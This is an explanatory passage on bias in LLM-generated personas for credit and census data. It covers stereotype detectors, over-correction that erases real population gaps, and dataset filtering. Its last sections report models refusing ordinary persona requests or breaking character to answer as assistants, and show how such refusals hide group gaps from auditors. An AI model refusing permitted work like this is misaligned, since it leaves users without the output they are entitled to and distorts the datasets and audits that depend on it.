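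Software can also check the text for stereotypes. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) trained a detector to do this, but its interviews with caregivers and specialists also found stereotypes in the interface and the style of interaction. The paper concludes that human feedback remains essential. A detector that checks one profile at a time also misses patterns across profiles, such as a model describing every divorced woman as resilient.

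### Over-correction and refusals

Removing a stereotype can make profiles represent the population less accurately. Suppose the real gap between married and never-married people is 56 points, but a model's profiles show a gap of 90. If an instruction to avoid bias eliminates the gap, the error grows from 34 points to 56. A gap of zero would be correct if the model were instead scoring real people with the same payment record.

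The same ambiguity affects the census-based personas. Bae points out that personas designed to challenge stereotypes can look the same in the data as personas that lost the links between their data fields by accident. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues suggest deliberately pairing women with subjects such as finance and coding to make the wording more even. That could help in a bias test, but a bank that used those personas to plan its products would misjudge its customers.

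*NeMo Data Designer* warns that filtering out low-quality records can remove rare or difficult cases and unbalance a balanced dataset. It recommends auditing the rejected records as well as the accepted ones.

Refusals cause a similar problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* excluded replies in which the model stopped playing the persona and answered as an AI assistant, which happened most often with Gemma 3 27B. Excluding these replies is reasonable in a study of prompt wording, but a bank of profiles would still be missing those people.

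Refusals can also hide the direction of a gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests for profiles of divorced people, and 32 of the 80 profiles it writes have a credit score above 700. If it had answered every request, the share could have been anywhere from 32 to 52 percent. If the model answers every request for profiles of married people, and 45 percent of those profiles have a score above 700, an auditor can't tell which group it would have favoured without the refusals.
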